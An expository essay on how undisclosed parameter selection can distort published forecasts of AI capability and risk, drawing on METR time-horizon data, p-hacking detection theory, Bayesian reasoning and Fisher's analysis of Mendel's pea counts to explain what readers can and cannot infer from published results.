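# Detecting undisclosed parameter selection in published forecasts of AI capability and risk

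## How a forecast can hide the settings that were tried

Undisclosed parameter selection happens when forecasters run several versions of a mathematical model, look at the results, and publish only some of them without telling readers about the rest. The published forecast may still turn out right, but readers are less able to judge it. A close match with past data, or a narrow range of predicted dates, means much less if the forecasters picked it from a hundred attempts than if it came from the first. Statistics, climate science and finance each have a literature on the problem. Forecasts of AI capability and risk are vulnerable to it too, because many come from models with a lot of adjustable parameters and only a few years of data to estimate them.

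Outsiders seldom check these models. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They count the lack of independent validation among the field's main weaknesses and note that decision-makers already rely on its methods.

### From settings to a headline

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict when AI systems will be able to do work that takes a programmer a month. She first picks a model, a set of equations that turns inputs into a date. The equations contain adjustable numbers called parameters, such as the rate at which a capability grows. A parameter setting is a choice of value for every parameter, and a run is the model's output under one setting.

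Some forecasters use a single setting, while others use Monte Carlo simulation. They give each parameter a probability distribution (a stated distribution, if they say what it was before running the model), and a computer draws a value at random from each distribution, thousands of times. Each set of values is a setting and produces one run, and the spread of results across the runs becomes the published uncertainty.

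The forecaster then usually runs the model over past dates and compares the results with what happened, which is called a backcast. If the backcast misses, she may adjust the parameters until it fits; this is calibration if she does it openly. Finally, she publishes the forecast, typically as a figure with a few curves and a headline number such as a median year or a probability. She may reduce thousands of runs to these few curves, and a reader can't tell from the published page whether they came from her first attempt or her fortieth.

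### Three kinds of forecast

The simplest kind of forecast extends a measured trend. The research organisation METR maintains a page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates as it tests new systems. The page defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI system completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The term is easy to misread, and METR (2026) had to point out in January that it does not mean the length of time an AI can work independently.

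The horizon is itself the output of a fitted model. METR assumes that a system's chance of success on a task falls with the task's length *t* along an S-shaped curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *h* is the 50% horizon (*p* is one half when *t* = *h*), and β sets how steeply success falls off. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). A forecaster then fits a second line to the logarithms of these horizons against the systems' release dates, and extends it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth may have accelerated from 2024.

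The range of possible settings is wide. In March 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take 3.8 more doublings, which is 27 months at seven months per doubling and 15 months at four. There are respectable arguments for both values, so this one parameter can move the date by a year. Changing the forecasting model can move it further. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tied growth in the horizon to growth in computing power and assumed OpenAI's own projection of its computing power. In their forecast, one-month horizons at 80% reliability arrived seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests.

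A second kind of forecast simulates AI research speeding itself up. In Tom Davidson's model of 2023, which Sarma and colleagues describe, AI systems take over part of the research that produces better AI systems, and the gains feed back. The parameters include the rate at which AI can substitute for human researchers, the fall in hardware costs and the gains in training efficiency. The output is a distribution over how long the step from human-level to far superhuman systems would take. Sarma and colleagues judge that the parameters for the automation of research are highly uncertain and also dominate the output, an awkward combination. (The timelines model behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of 2025, mixes this approach with extrapolation of the time horizon.)

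Risk estimates often take a third form, a product of several probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) multiplies six of them to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

A product like this is sensitive to changes in its factors. Raising every factor by ten percentage points (capping the last at 100%) gives about 13%, and lowering every factor by ten gives about 1.6%. The report asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", and a May 2022 note raises the overall estimate to above 10%.

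In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) build a more elaborate version for nine types of cyberattack. They assign a distribution to each of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They then combine these distributions using Monte Carlo simulation.

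### Where selection enters

A forecaster can be selective when choosing which parameters to vary and how far, when changing something and rerunning the model, and when deciding which runs go into the figure. In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2023) deliberately used this kind of selection to make a new prediction method look better than it was. They did not expect the method to beat its rivals, and they fixed a plan in advance for testing it on simulated data. Under that plan, it performed almost identically to the standard method it was built on. They then altered the simulated data until the new method beat some rivals in some conditions, dropped the standard method from the comparison, and reported a favourable subset of the remaining results, which made the new method look superior. Their study compared statistical methods, so applying its result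 to AI forecasts is an inference, though forecasters have the same opportunities to be selective.

A forecaster who runs 200 settings and shows only 20 can select them in two ways, which damage different parts of the forecast. Selection on fit keeps the 20 settings whose runs best match past data, so the backcast looks excellent partly because the poor matches were left out. Selection on the conclusion keeps the 20 whose runs give the answer the forecaster wants, such as a date before 2030. The backcast may then look ordinary, but the prediction covers a narrower range than the model supports and is skewed toward that answer.

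A forecaster can also do both, first keeping the settings that fit past data and then choosing from them the ones that give a convenient date. When a forecast multiplies the probabilities of events that have never happened, there is no backcast to improve, so the forecaster can select settings only by their effect on the conclusion.

Two hundred settings is not many. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) points out that a trading strategy with just seven parameters, each with two possible values, has 128 combinations.

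### The ten correct predictions

An old share-tipping fraud shows why the number of attempts matters. An adviser writes to 1,024 people, giving each a different series of ten yes-or-no predictions about whether a share will rise in each of the next ten months. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes, so the letters cover every possibility and exactly one person sees ten correct predictions. The adviser looks brilliant to that person, but the eleventh prediction will be no better than a coin toss. In the version Bailey and colleagues tell, the adviser writes month by month and drops everyone who received a wrong prediction, which also leaves one person who has seen ten correct ones.

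He then prints the winning series in an advertisement. If he had written only one series, guessing would have given him a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect record, so a reader would have good reason to think he was doing better than guessing. Because he wrote all 1,024, he was certain to have a perfect one to print, and its record is no evidence of skill. The advertisement would read the same in both cases because it leaves out how many series he wrote. Bailey and colleagues argue that in finance, nobody can assess the risk that a chosen configuration fits the past by luck unless researchers report how many they tried.

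The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI forecasts. The adviser's letters reflect no knowledge, whereas a setting may fit past data because it is closer to the truth. Runs of one model also resemble each other far more than random series do, so a thousand of them are not a thousand independent guesses. A backcast chosen from many probably keeps some value as evidence, but the reader cannot work out how much without knowing what else the authors tried.

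### The same act in the open

Forecasters routinely adjust and discard settings, and mostly they should. In calibration, the forecaster chooses the settings that best fit known data and tells the reader so. If she says she tuned her model to the years 2019 to 2025, the reader knows not to count its match with those years as a success and can ask how it does on data not used in the tuning. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an extrapolation of METR's time horizons, includes such a check by fitting the trend to models released before a chosen date and comparing the result with models measured later. It also reports both of its starting years for the trend, 2019 and 2023, when a less scrupulous forecaster could have reported only the one that better suited their argument.

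Sensitivity analysis goes further and reports how much the result changes with the method. In March, after correcting a modelling mistake that had inflated recent 50% horizons by up to about a quarter, METR (2026) refitted its data with a range of alternative curves. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, which METR also considers reasonable, cut the 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Someone who wanted progress to look slower could have published only the second number and defended it without saying anything false. METR published both, and scored the alternative curves on groups of tasks held out from the fitting.

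Expert judgement differs from both because the values come from people's beliefs about the world, not from the model's output. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates on one of their attack types, had them discuss their differences, and asked again. They also had language models play the part of experts, got lower estimates of total risk, and reported the disagreement. Judgement starts to become selection on the conclusion when an expert changes an input because the final number made them uncomfortable. This can be reasonable, since a surprising output may reveal a careless input, but the reader needs to know that the output influenced the choice of input.

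Leaving things out can be legitimate, and Pawel and colleagues say there is often a fine line between questionable and legitimate practice. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models. One of its reasons was that some models were so far from the frontier at release that they were unlikely to change the trend. METR therefore based the choice partly on its expected effect on the result, but it disclosed this, so readers who disagree can object.

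Forecasters can do this without bad intent. A forecaster who gets an odd result looks for a bug, but she doesn't do the same when the result looks right. After a few rounds, she has chosen her settings for the conclusion they produce, without deciding to. Bailey and colleagues criticize the practice harshly, but they think most of the analysts involved believe their results. AI tools may be making the problem worse. In *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, Ashton (2026) argues that an analyst working through an AI assistant can try a new specification in seconds, and that the exchange leaves no auditable record by default. She writes about causal analysis in economics, but forecasters who build models with the same assistants presumably run the same risk.

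### What the reader has in hand

The tests a reader can run depend on what the authors released. There are three levels of access, and "outputs alone" means the first two.

| Level | What the reader has | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The headline number and the figure | Reading the curves off the figure and comparing them with past data and with each other |
| 2 | These plus a parameter table, listing the parameters with their values or stated distributions | Checking whether the published runs look like what those distributions would produce |
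| 3 | These plus code and data | Running the model under settings that the authors did not show |

METR's time horizons are at the third level, because METR offers both its analysis code and its raw data for download. Murray and colleagues were closer to the second when they published, since they gave their estimated parameters in an appendix and promised the code for their simulated experts later. The six-factor risk estimate doesn't fit the scheme neatly, because the whole model consists of multiplying the parameters in its table, which anyone can do on paper.

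Even at the third level, a reader who has the code can find out what the model produces under any setting, but not which settings the authors tried before they chose the published ones. The reader would need a run log to learn that, meaning a complete record of the settings tried and their results.

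## What published results can and cannot reveal

Without a run log, a reader who suspects selection has to infer it from the published results. Economists have studied a similar problem called p-hacking, in which a researcher analyses data in several ways and reports the analysis that came out best. They have shown that in some cases no test can detect p-hacking from published results, however many results are collected. Their theorems are about statistical studies, so applying them to AI forecasts requires a further inference.

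### Honest explanations

Most of this work uses the t-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error (the typical size of chance error). If a study estimates that a training course raises wages by $600 a year, with a standard error of $300, the t-statistic is 2. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its t-statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because a course with no effect would produce values that extreme only 5% of the time. The p-value expresses this as a probability, the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect.

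Faridani (2026), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, starts from a standard model of honest reporting:

$$T = H + Z$$

Here *T* is the reported t-statistic and *H* is the true effect, measured in standard errors. *Z* is noise, independent of *H* and normally distributed (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. If the course raises wages by $300, *H* is 1, and *T* in an honest study might be 0.2 or 2.3, depending on *Z*. True effects differ from study to study, nobody observes them, and Faridani assumes nothing about their distribution.

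A histogram of honestly reported t-statistics is therefore a histogram of true effects blurred by noise. It can have many shapes, but not all. For example, it can't jump suddenly from one height to another, and its variance can't be below 1, because the noise alone contributes that much.

Faridani's null hypothesis is that some distribution of true effects, combined with honest reporting, would produce exactly the published histogram. When this holds, the results have an honest explanation (Faridani also calls it an alibi), meaning one that involves no selection. That explanation can fit perfectly even if it is false and researchers did select their results. The selection is then undetectable, because a valid test, which limits false alarms to a fixed rate such as 5%, will flag that histogram no more often than it would flag honest results.

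### Stopping at a threshold

Some kinds of selection are detectable whatever the true effects are. Suppose a researcher publishes her first result if it is significant, and otherwise runs a second analysis and publishes the larger of the two t-statistics. She always publishes a first result just above the significance threshold, but publishes one just below it only if the second result is lower. This creates a jump at the threshold in the histogram of published t-statistics, which could not occur without selection.

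The jump may be small, though. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2024), in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking*, derive the shape of the curve for a researcher who has two independent datasets and uses a one-sided test, which counts only positive effects and has its 5% threshold at 1.645. Under their formula, when the true effect is zero, results are 2.6% denser just above the threshold than just below it. The difference is about 18% for a true effect of one standard error and 88% for a true effect of two. Seeing the jump may therefore take a very large number of studies, and the jump is smallest when there is no true effect, which is when the selection misleads readers most.

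### Reporting the largest result

Now suppose the researcher ignores the threshold. She always runs two analyses and reports the larger t-statistic. If the true effects across studies follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the published results have this distribution:

$$T = \underbrace{Z_1}_{\text{true effect}} + \underbrace{\max(Z_2, Z_3)}_{\text{noise, after picking the larger}}$$

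where the three *Z*s are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Faridani's observation is that the labels can be swapped. Take an honest literature in which the true effects happen to be distributed like max(*Z*₂, *Z*₃), and the noise is *Z*₁. The sum is the same, so the histogram is the same. In the honest literature the average true effect is 0.56 standard errors, and in the p-hacked one it is zero. Nothing in the published t-statistics can tell a reader which of the two she is looking at.

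The result extends to a researcher who reports the largest of *k* results that all have correlation ρ with each other. Suppose the true effects contain a normally distributed component with variance *s*², plus anything else. The selection is then undetectable if

$$s^2 \geq (1-\rho)\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

To see why, split the noise in the largest result into the average noise of all *k* results and the amount by which its noise exceeds that average. These two parts are independent. The average is normally distributed with variance ρ + (1−ρ)/*k*, which is less than the variance of 1 expected without selection. But the true effects have normal spread of their own. If that spread makes up the missing variance, it and the average noise together can look like the noise in an unselected result, and the excess from picking the largest can look like a true effect.

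The required variance is 0.5 with two independent results and 0.95 with twenty. It never exceeds 1, so normally distributed true effects with a standard deviation of one standard error can hide a search through any number of results. The required variance is smaller if the results are positively correlated. For twenty results with a correlation of 0.9, it is only 0.095.

The same behaviour can be detectable when the true effects don't vary. If every true effect is zero and each researcher reports the largest of eight independent results, the histogram looks smooth, but its variance is 0.37, whereas honest reporting would give a variance of at least 1. If the true effects instead have a variance of 1, the same selection no longer leaves this trace. Whether a reader can detect this kind of selection therefore depends on how much the true effects vary, which she doesn't know.

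### Reporting the smallest standard error

A researcher can also keep her estimate and choose among ways of calculating its standard error, since a smaller standard error makes the t-statistic larger. Faridani proves that this selection is undetectable for two-sided tests, whatever the distribution of true effects, if the researcher always reports the estimate honestly and its noise is independent of the standard errors she chooses between.

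If she reports a standard error half the correct size, her t-statistic is 2(*H* + *Z*), and the noise in it has variance 4. Normal noise with variance 4 has the same distribution as normal noise with variance 1 plus an independent normal quantity with variance 3, so a reader can attribute the extra 3 to widely varying true effects. If all the true effects are in fact zero, about 33% of studies will report a significant effect instead of 5%, and the histogram will look exactly like one from honestly reported studies with many substantial effects, some positive and some negative.

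The trick does leave a trace when tests are one-sided, because the researcher then wants a small standard error if her estimate is positive and a large one if it is negative. Switching from one to the other produces a break at zero.

### The harm has no upper limit

Journals can produce the same confusion without any p-hacking. Faridani imagines an editor who uses each t-statistic to calculate the probability that the true effect is positive, then publishes the study with that probability. If the true effects follow a standard normal distribution, the published histogram is identical to that of an honest literature in which every true effect is positive, even though a third of the published studies have a negative true effect.

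If the editor set a bar higher than zero, the published effects would look even larger. Faridani shows that when true effects have no upper limit, this kind of selection can inflate the typical published effect by any amount without leaving a trace. Readers can sometimes put a lower bound on the share of results that selection has affected, but to put an upper bound on the damage, they would have to supplement the t-statistics with an assumption about how the selection worked. A clean histogram may therefore come from a literature with no selection or from one with a great deal.

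### How well the tests work

Even detectable selection is hard to detect in practice. *Detecting p-hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2021) derives how p-values must be distributed across studies without p-hacking, so that a test can check for violations. For most common statistical tests, the p-value curve never rises as p increases and never jumps. For t-tests, the curve must also flatten out in a particular way, and its height has an upper limit.

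The ceiling helps detect researchers who report only their best result, because their curves often fall smoothly and pass the simpler checks. For one-sided tests, studies that all have true effect *h* give a curve of height exp(*hz* − *h*²/2), where *z* is the t-statistic that corresponds to the p-value. This height is largest when *h* = *z*, and mixing studies with different effects can't raise the curve above that maximum. At p = 0.05 the ceiling is exp(1.645²/2), or about 3.9. If every true effect is zero and each researcher reports the best result from twenty independent datasets, the curve's height at p = 0.05 is about 7.5, which exceeds the ceiling.

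Elliott and his co-authors applied six tests to 49,838 results from three leading economics journals, and four of the tests found violations. But 427 of the results had a t-statistic of exactly 2, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.046, just below the usual threshold. Rounding produces clusters like this, and p-hacking might too. When they added random digits to undo the rounding, none of the six tests found a violation in the full sample. Innocent rounding can evidently produce much the same pattern as selection.

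The 2024 paper measured how often the tests detect p-hacking. It simulated collections of 5,000 p-values in which no true effect existed and half the researchers p-hacked, then applied the tests to the p-values below 0.15. Some of the p-hackers searched until they reached significance, while others tried everything and reported the smallest p-value. The table gives the highest detection rate among six tests, each with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. In the last column, journals are also ten times as likely to publish a significant result as an insignificant one.

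| What the researcher varies | Stops at significance | Reports the best result | Reports the best result, and journals favour significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control variables in a regression | 70% | 5% | 99.9% |
| Instruments (variables used to isolate a causal effect) | 95% | 14% | 100% |
| Time lags allowed for in the standard error | 22% | 8% | 99.5% |
| Grouping of observations in the standard error | 24% | 5% | 99.5% |

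In two of the four cases, the best test flagged researchers who report their best result no more often than it would have raised false alarms. In the last column, the tests almost always find something, but it is mainly the journals' preference about what to publish. Elliott and colleagues point out that without further assumptions, nobody can tell p-hacking from publication bias in the distribution of p-values. Even a clear sign of selection may therefore not reveal whether researchers or journals were responsible.

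Part of the weakness lay in the tests. Faridani proposes one that measures the distance from the published histogram to the nearest honest one, and proves that with enough data it will find every kind of selection that is detectable at all. He tried it on simulated collections of 1,500 real medical trials. When every trial reported its most significant outcome, his test raised the alarm 71% to 78% of the time, depending on how he handled rounding, and none of seven older tests did so more than 5% of the time. On actual publications it found distortions in all four types of economics study that he examined and none in a set of 5,310 large medical trials. (An alarm can have another cause here too. If many of the original t-tests were invalid to begin with, the histogram will be distorted without any selection.)

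No test can get past a further limit. Faridani shows that when true effects are spread over a continuous range, no valid test can detect selection by a share of researchers on the order of 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of published results. For 10,000 results, 1/√*n* is 1%, and for 100 results it is 10%. (The theorem is about what happens as *n* grows, so these figures indicate a scale and are not exact cut-offs.)

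Random error in a histogram also shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so a well-aimed test would ordinarily catch a distortion of about that size some of the time. But for any slight distortion, some slight change in the distribution of true effects would produce almost the same one. A reader who doesn't know the true effects must allow for that possibility, and the difference that remains is too small to distinguish from random error. So when true effects vary, a test that finds nothing is weak evidence of honesty.

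### What carries over to a forecast

Someone reading a forecast of AI progress may have only one date to examine, whereas these economists had thousands of results. A single t-statistic of 2.4 always has an honest explanation, since the true effect might be 2.4 and the noise zero. A single published date always has one too, since the forecaster may have expected that date. The point about dates is an inference from Faridani's results, not one of his theorems.

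In the earlier extrapolation to one-month time horizons, a doubling time of four months gave a date 15 months away. One forecaster could reach that date by trying every doubling time between four and seven months and publishing the earliest result. Another could conclude from the recent data that four months is right and run her model once. Both would publish the same 15-month forecast, equation and parameter table.

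The published date can be far from the forecaster's real expectation. Suppose her runs are normally distributed around 2034 with a standard deviation of three years. The earliest of 20 independent runs will fall on average 5.6 years before that, in 2028. If she publishes that run, her forecast will look like that of a colleague whose central estimate really is 2028.

Collecting many forecasts might seem to solve this, but the relabelling argument applies to the earliest of *k* runs just as it does to the largest of *k* results. If forecasters' honest expectations vary at least as much as the runs of one forecaster's model, and both vary normally, the selected dates will look like honest disagreement. Forecasts also lack something that t-statistics have. The noise in an honest t-statistic has a known distribution, which is how Faridani can say that certain histograms are impossible. Nobody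 knows the equivalent for forecasts, so fewer patterns can be ruled out. Even a cluster of forecasts just before 2030, the counterpart of a jump at a threshold, could come from a liking for round numbers. (Correlations across models are a separate kind of evidence.)

A forecaster can choose the narrowest interval to publish, just as a researcher can choose the smallest standard error. She might calculate her uncertainty by letting all the parameters vary, by fixing some of them, or by leaving out doubts about the model itself. If she publishes the narrowest range, she looks like someone who honestly has less doubt. Suppose her correct 80% interval runs from 2028 to 2040, and she publishes one half as wide with the same centre, 2031 to 2037. If her uncertainty is normally distributed, the outcome will fall outside the published interval about 52% of the time instead of 20%. But a single miss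 wouldn't expose her, because a correct 80% interval also misses one time in five.

The limits above apply when a forecast gives only a single date or interval. If the authors also publish a backcast or their stated distributions, the reader may find real evidence of selection, and she then needs a way to decide how much weight to give it.

### Weighing a sign

The rule for this comes from Bayes' theorem:

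$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{selection})}{P(\text{sign} \mid \text{honest explanation})}$$

Prior odds are the reader's odds of selection before she sees the sign, and posterior odds are what her odds should be afterwards. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the sign if the authors selected their runs divided by its probability if they didn't. A ratio of 4 turns odds of 1 to 4 (a 20% probability) into even odds, while a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

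For researchers who vary their control variables and stop at significance, the best test in the table raises an alarm 70% of the time, against a nominal 5% for honest researchers. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of this kind of p-hacking by 14, and no alarm multiplies them by 30/95, or about a third. For researchers who report their best result, the alarm rate is 5%, the same as for honest researchers, so neither outcome of the test changes the odds.

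A forecaster who kept the best 20 of 200 settings could produce a backcast that matches past data very closely, but a reader also has to consider what else would produce that match. The most common other explanation is ordinary calibration that the write-up leaves out. A fitting algorithm tries many settings and keeps the one that matches best, so it will often give the same curve as a search by hand. Where both explanations predict the same output, the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

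Suppose the reader starts with three possibilities and these made-up probabilities:

| What the authors did | Probability before | Chance of a very close backcast | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed search over settings | 20% | 90% | 31% |
| Ordinary calibration, not reported | 40% | 90% | 62% |
| No adjustment to past data | 40% | 10% | 7% |

The close backcast is strong evidence that the authors adjusted the model. It makes an undisclosed search more likely, but it raises the probability of unreported calibration by the same factor, so calibration remains twice as likely. Even if an unadjusted model could never fit that well, the probability of an undisclosed search would rise only to a third. Evidence of this kind can show that somebody probably tuned the model to the past, but not how. That is enough for some purposes, because the backcast shouldn't count as a success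 in either case.

To tell whether parameters were selected for the conclusion they give or calibrated to past data, a reader needs evidence that is more likely under one explanation than the other. Suppose the published settings fit the past somewhat worse than available alternatives, and all give earlier dates than those alternatives. Ordinary calibration would explain that pattern poorly, and selection for the conclusion would explain it better. The reader also needs to estimate how probable the evidence is under each explanation. When the evidence is a close backcast, a test of fit can supply both probabilities if enough about the model has been published.

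Motive is even harder to determine. A forecaster might discard late dates to win an argument or because they look like bugs, and may keep exactly the same runs either way. If so, the likelihood ratio between deliberate and accidental selection is 1, and a reader can't tell from the published outputs which it was.

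## Testing whether one forecast fits the past too closely

Measurements contain chance errors, so even a perfect model of the past should miss them by a certain amount. If a backcast misses by much less than that, somebody probably adjusted it. Readers can check this more easily than the selection in Faridani's undetectable cases, because they know what was measured, and whoever measured it has usually estimated the size of the error.

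Two tests can quantify the suspicion that a forecast fits the past too closely. A chi-squared test compares the model's errors on past data with the error bars on that data, and a reader can do it with a curve read off a figure. A rank test compares the published run with other runs of the same model, so it needs a parameter table and enough detail to run the model. Both tests suit any forecast that comes with a backcast, such as the AI 2027 timelines model.

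### Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel's pea counts, from the experiments that founded genetics between 1856 and 1863, are the best-known case of data that looked too good to be true. His theory predicted simple ratios among the offspring of hybrids, such as three round seeds for every wrinkled one. In one experiment he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, close to the predicted 5,493 and 1,831.

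The statistician Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, asked whether misses like this were large enough. He measured them with the chi-squared statistic:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(\text{observed} - \text{expected})^2}{\text{expected}}$$

For the round and wrinkled seeds, this is 19²/5,493 + 19²/1,831, or about 0.26. To judge that number, a reader needs the degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways the data could have departed from the prediction. Here there is only one, because the total and the number of round seeds determine the number of wrinkled seeds. If the theory is right and nobody has interfered with the data, chi-squared equals the degrees of freedom on average. A value of 0.26 is below the average of 1 but quite ordinary, because about 39% of honest repeats would fit at least as well.

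Fisher then added up the results. For independent experiments, both the chi-squared values and the degrees of freedom can simply be summed.

| Mendel's experiments | Degrees of freedom | Chi-squared | Chance of a fit at least this close |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trait, 3:1 ratios | 7 | 2.1 | 5% |
| One trait, 2:1 ratios | 8 | 5.2 | 26% |
| Two traits together | 8 | 2.8 | 6% |
| Make-up of egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.7 | 0.13% |
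| Three traits together | 26 | 15.3 | 5% |
| Seed counts from single plants | 20 | 12.5 | 10% |
| All | 84 | 41.6 | 0.007% |

Most of the rows would raise little suspicion alone, but every row is below its expected value, and the total is half what it should be. Fisher put the chance of a fit this close at 7 in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, simulated the experiments a million times and got 2 in 100,000.

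Fisher also found a result that is harder to attribute to luck. To learn whether a plant was a hybrid, Mendel grew ten of its offspring and looked for the hidden trait. A hybrid has a (3/4)¹⁰ chance, or 5.6%, of producing ten offspring that don't show it, so Mendel should have mistaken some hybrids for pure plants and counted about 378 hybrids among 600 plants. He seems not to have noticed this problem, so he expected 400, and he reported 399. Fisher calculated that chance would produce an error this favorable to Mendel's expectation once in 29 trials, or once in 444 when he included similar data from the three-trait experiment. Careful work would have brought the counts closer to the correct values, but they were closer to the slightly wrong ones Mendel expected.

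Fisher concluded that someone had falsified most of the data, and suggested an assistant "who knew too well what was expected". Radick (2022), in *Mendel the fraud?*, quotes a letter in which he called the data "practically all faked" while still defending Mendel's own honesty. (Radick also points out that the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon had noticed the close fit in 1901.)

People have argued about the cause ever since. Pires and Branco offer an explanation in which nobody falsified a count. If Mendel repeated any experiment whose fit was among the worst fifth and reported only the better of the two results, totals as low as his would occur about one time in three. The explanation fits the data less well if he chose at random which experiments to repeat. This would be selection on fit, which they believe was unconscious. Mendel's own paper gives mixed evidence. He repeated one trial after a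 disappointing 60:40 ratio, but he printed both results. He also mentioned several further experiments without giving figures, and Pires and Branco can only guess that those came out worse.

Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019), in *Mendel's pea crosses*, argue that the close match between Mendel's results and his predictions needs no explanation. They say Mendel may have scored two of his traits on the same plants, in which case the results were not independent and Fisher should not have added them up. They also regroup the data to include four plants that Mendel described separately, which raises the total chi-squared from 48.9 in an earlier analysis (84 expected) to between 86 and 91 (88 expected). The objection about independence is serious, but the regrouping is less convincing because Mendel described those four plants as extremes, and they alone contribute about 41 to the new total.

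Ninety years after Fisher's paper, scholars still disagree about whether an assistant cheated, Mendel left out bad results, or Fisher's assumptions were wrong. A reader who finds a suspiciously good backcast may well be similarly unable to establish why the fit is so close.

Selection of this kind can also make a wrong theory look right. Pires and Branco consider a theory that predicts a 50% success rate when the true rate is 45%. With 100 observations per experiment, researchers can easily make the results appear to fit the theory by repeating the experiments that fit badly and reporting the better result. This gets harder with more observations per experiment. AI forecasts rest on short records, so selection can presumably make a wrong forecast look right easily too, but Pires and Branco did not study forecasts.

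### Chi-squared for a backcast

A backcast usually predicts quantities and not counts, so the formula changes slightly:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\frac{m_i - f_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

Here *m* is a measured value, *f* is the backcast for the same date, σ is the standard error of the measurement, and *n* is the number of data points.

Errors in time horizons are roughly proportional to the horizon, so it makes sense to work with logarithms. In January 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 (METR has since corrected its method). The natural logarithms of those limits differ by 1.46. A 95% interval spans about 3.92 standard errors, so one standard error is 0.37. If a backcast gave 400 minutes, it would miss by ln(400/320) = 0.22, or 0.6 standard errors, and add 0.6² = 0.36 to chi-squared. Horizons above 16 hours are best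 left out, because METR considers them unreliable with its current tasks.

If the model is right, the error bars are accurate and the errors are independent, each point adds 1 on average, so *n* points have *n* degrees of freedom. Fitting reduces this. When a forecaster adjusts a parameter to match the data, she moves the curve toward the measurements, including their chance errors, and the misses shrink. Each fitted parameter uses up one degree of freedom. (This is exact when the curve responds in proportion to the parameters, and otherwise approximate.)

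METR's January table counts 11 state-of-the-art models, so consider a backcast with 11 data points and a chi-squared of 2.6. It typically misses by about half a standard error. Whether that is surprising depends on how much fitting went into it:

| Parameters fitted | Degrees of freedom left | Chance of 2.6 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.24 |

If the authors say they chose every parameter without looking at these 11 points, their account requires a 1-in-200 coincidence, whereas the match is unremarkable if they say they fitted six parameters.

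The 0.005 is the probability of a value of 2.6 or lower if the authors fitted no parameters, not the probability that they are telling the truth. The likelihood-ratio rule instead requires comparing the heights of the two accounts' chi-squared curves at 2.6. A value of 2.6 is about 18 times as likely if the authors fitted six parameters as if they fitted none, and about 6 times as likely if they fitted three. These ratios are evidence of fitting, but the fitting may only be unreported calibration. They are also little help in judging the forecast's quality, for which its errors on new data are a better guide.

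### Why a search uses up degrees of freedom

When authors try 200 settings by hand and keep the run closest to the data, their published curve depends on the data, because different measurements would have led them to keep a different run. They may still sincerely say that they fitted nothing, since they never ran a fitting algorithm.

*Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) uses a definition that covers both cases. It counts the degrees of freedom used by any procedure that turns data into fitted values, assuming independent errors of equal variance σ²:

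$$\text{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{Cov}(f_i, m_i)$$

The covariance measures how closely each fitted value follows the chance error in its own data point. It is zero for a run the authors fixed in advance, because that run can't respond to the errors. For a straight line fitted by least squares, the sum is 2, one for the slope and one for the level. The covariance is above zero for a search over settings, because the authors keep whichever run happens to follow the errors.

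The number of parameters in a final model can understate how much fitting went into choosing it. Statisticians have studied this for regressions in which a computer tries many combinations of variables and keeps the best few. *Degrees of Freedom* (2023) cites a proof that, when the variables are uncorrelated, this procedure uses more degrees of freedom than the final regression has coefficients, and it attributes the excess to the search. By analogy, a forecaster who tries several curve shapes and starting years has done more fitting than the parameters in her final equation suggest, although nobody seems to have calculated how much more for an AI forecast.

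Counting every parameter in the table can also overstate how much fitting was done. A model may have ten parameters that can change only the level, slope and curvature of the line over the past dates. Changes in some parameters can then cancel changes in others, so fitting all ten would use only about three degrees of freedom. In the 11-point example, the relevant figure would be 0.04.

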